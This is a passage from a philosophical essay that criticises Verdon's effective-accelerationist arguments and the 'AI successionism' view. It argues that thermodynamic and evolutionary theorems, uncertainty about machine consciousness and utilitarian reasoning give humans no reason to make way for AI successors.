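The theorem Verdon cites compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards. It implies that a process which gives off a lot of heat is hard to undo. This is much weaker than the core idea of e/acc, which *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies as a principle of thermodynamics that favours ever more complex and intelligent life. The theorem doesn't imply a trend towards more sophisticated ways of giving off heat. Energy can also be released quickly without complex or intelligent life, as when a forest fire releases the energy in wood much faster than the forest's animals do.

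Verdon's bridge premise is that we should help bring about whatever the universe favours. One reader of his notes objected by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her body feed younger living things. Verdon could reply that her death would do nothing for civilisation, but then he would be judging by what is good for civilisation and would no longer need to appeal to what the universe favours. He also writes of spreading "the light of consciousness" to the stars, but someone who values consciousness needs no trend in nature as a reason to protect it. The same applies to Julian Huxley's idea of progress.

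It therefore matters a great deal whether the successors would be conscious. Verdon tells his readers not to worry about intelligent "zombies" that feel nothing, because evolution would put them at a disadvantage, but he gives no evidence for this. Chess programs already beat every human player, and few people think they are conscious. If he is wrong, a civilisation of machines could spread across the galaxy without any of them being able to enjoy it.

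Verdon also argues that if every species had been afraid of its evolutionary offshoots, human intelligence would never have appeared. We are glad that nothing stopped our ancestors from evolving, so it may seem selfish to stop our successors. But a man whose grandparents met in a refugee camp can be glad he exists without approving of the war that sent them there. An offshoot also doesn't have to replace the species it came from, as wolves still exist alongside the dogs that descend from them.

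The movement has a stronger argument about regulation. Verdon says that governments know too little to steer a complex economy, and that many competing experiments will find uses for a technology that planners would miss. He supports this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. The theorem also applies to scam software, which would get better at spreading if it varied more. Verdon's point about what governments know is often right and doesn't need the theorem. But it concerns how people can best get what they want, so it gives them no reason to make way for machines.

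### Whether better minds would deserve our place

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Vox's definition of people who think AI is "our rightful heir". These people believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so even aligning them with human values would be wrong. Torres distinguishes this group from people who want transformed versions of humans to replace our species. According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, the writer Dan Faggella believes we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

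The best case for such a duty is probably utilitarian. If happiness is good no matter who has it, and our successors could have far more of it than we do, a world with them in it would be better. This argument uses the same bridge premise as Spencer, that the good is happiness. Evolution contributes only the prediction that our successors will be happier, which is uncertain because nobody knows whether AIs can feel anything.

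Even if AIs can have more happiness than humans, this is mainly an argument for creating them. Suppose humans have 10 units of happiness in total and the AIs have 1,000. A world with both has 1,010, which is better than a world with only the AIs. Replacing us would raise the total only if the AIs could get more happiness than we do from the resources we consume. If the energy that supports us could give them another 50 units, the total without us would be 1,050, and a strict utilitarian would have to prefer that world. Many people would see this as a reason to reject strict utilitarianism, because the same reasoning would justify a cheerful family taking a gloomy family's food.

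Moral superiority would not entitle AIs to push us aside, just as a kinder and wiser neighbour has no claim to your house. Such a neighbour would also be less likely than most people to try to take it. If AIs did become our moral superiors, we should likewise expect them to be unwilling to push aside people who wanted to stay.
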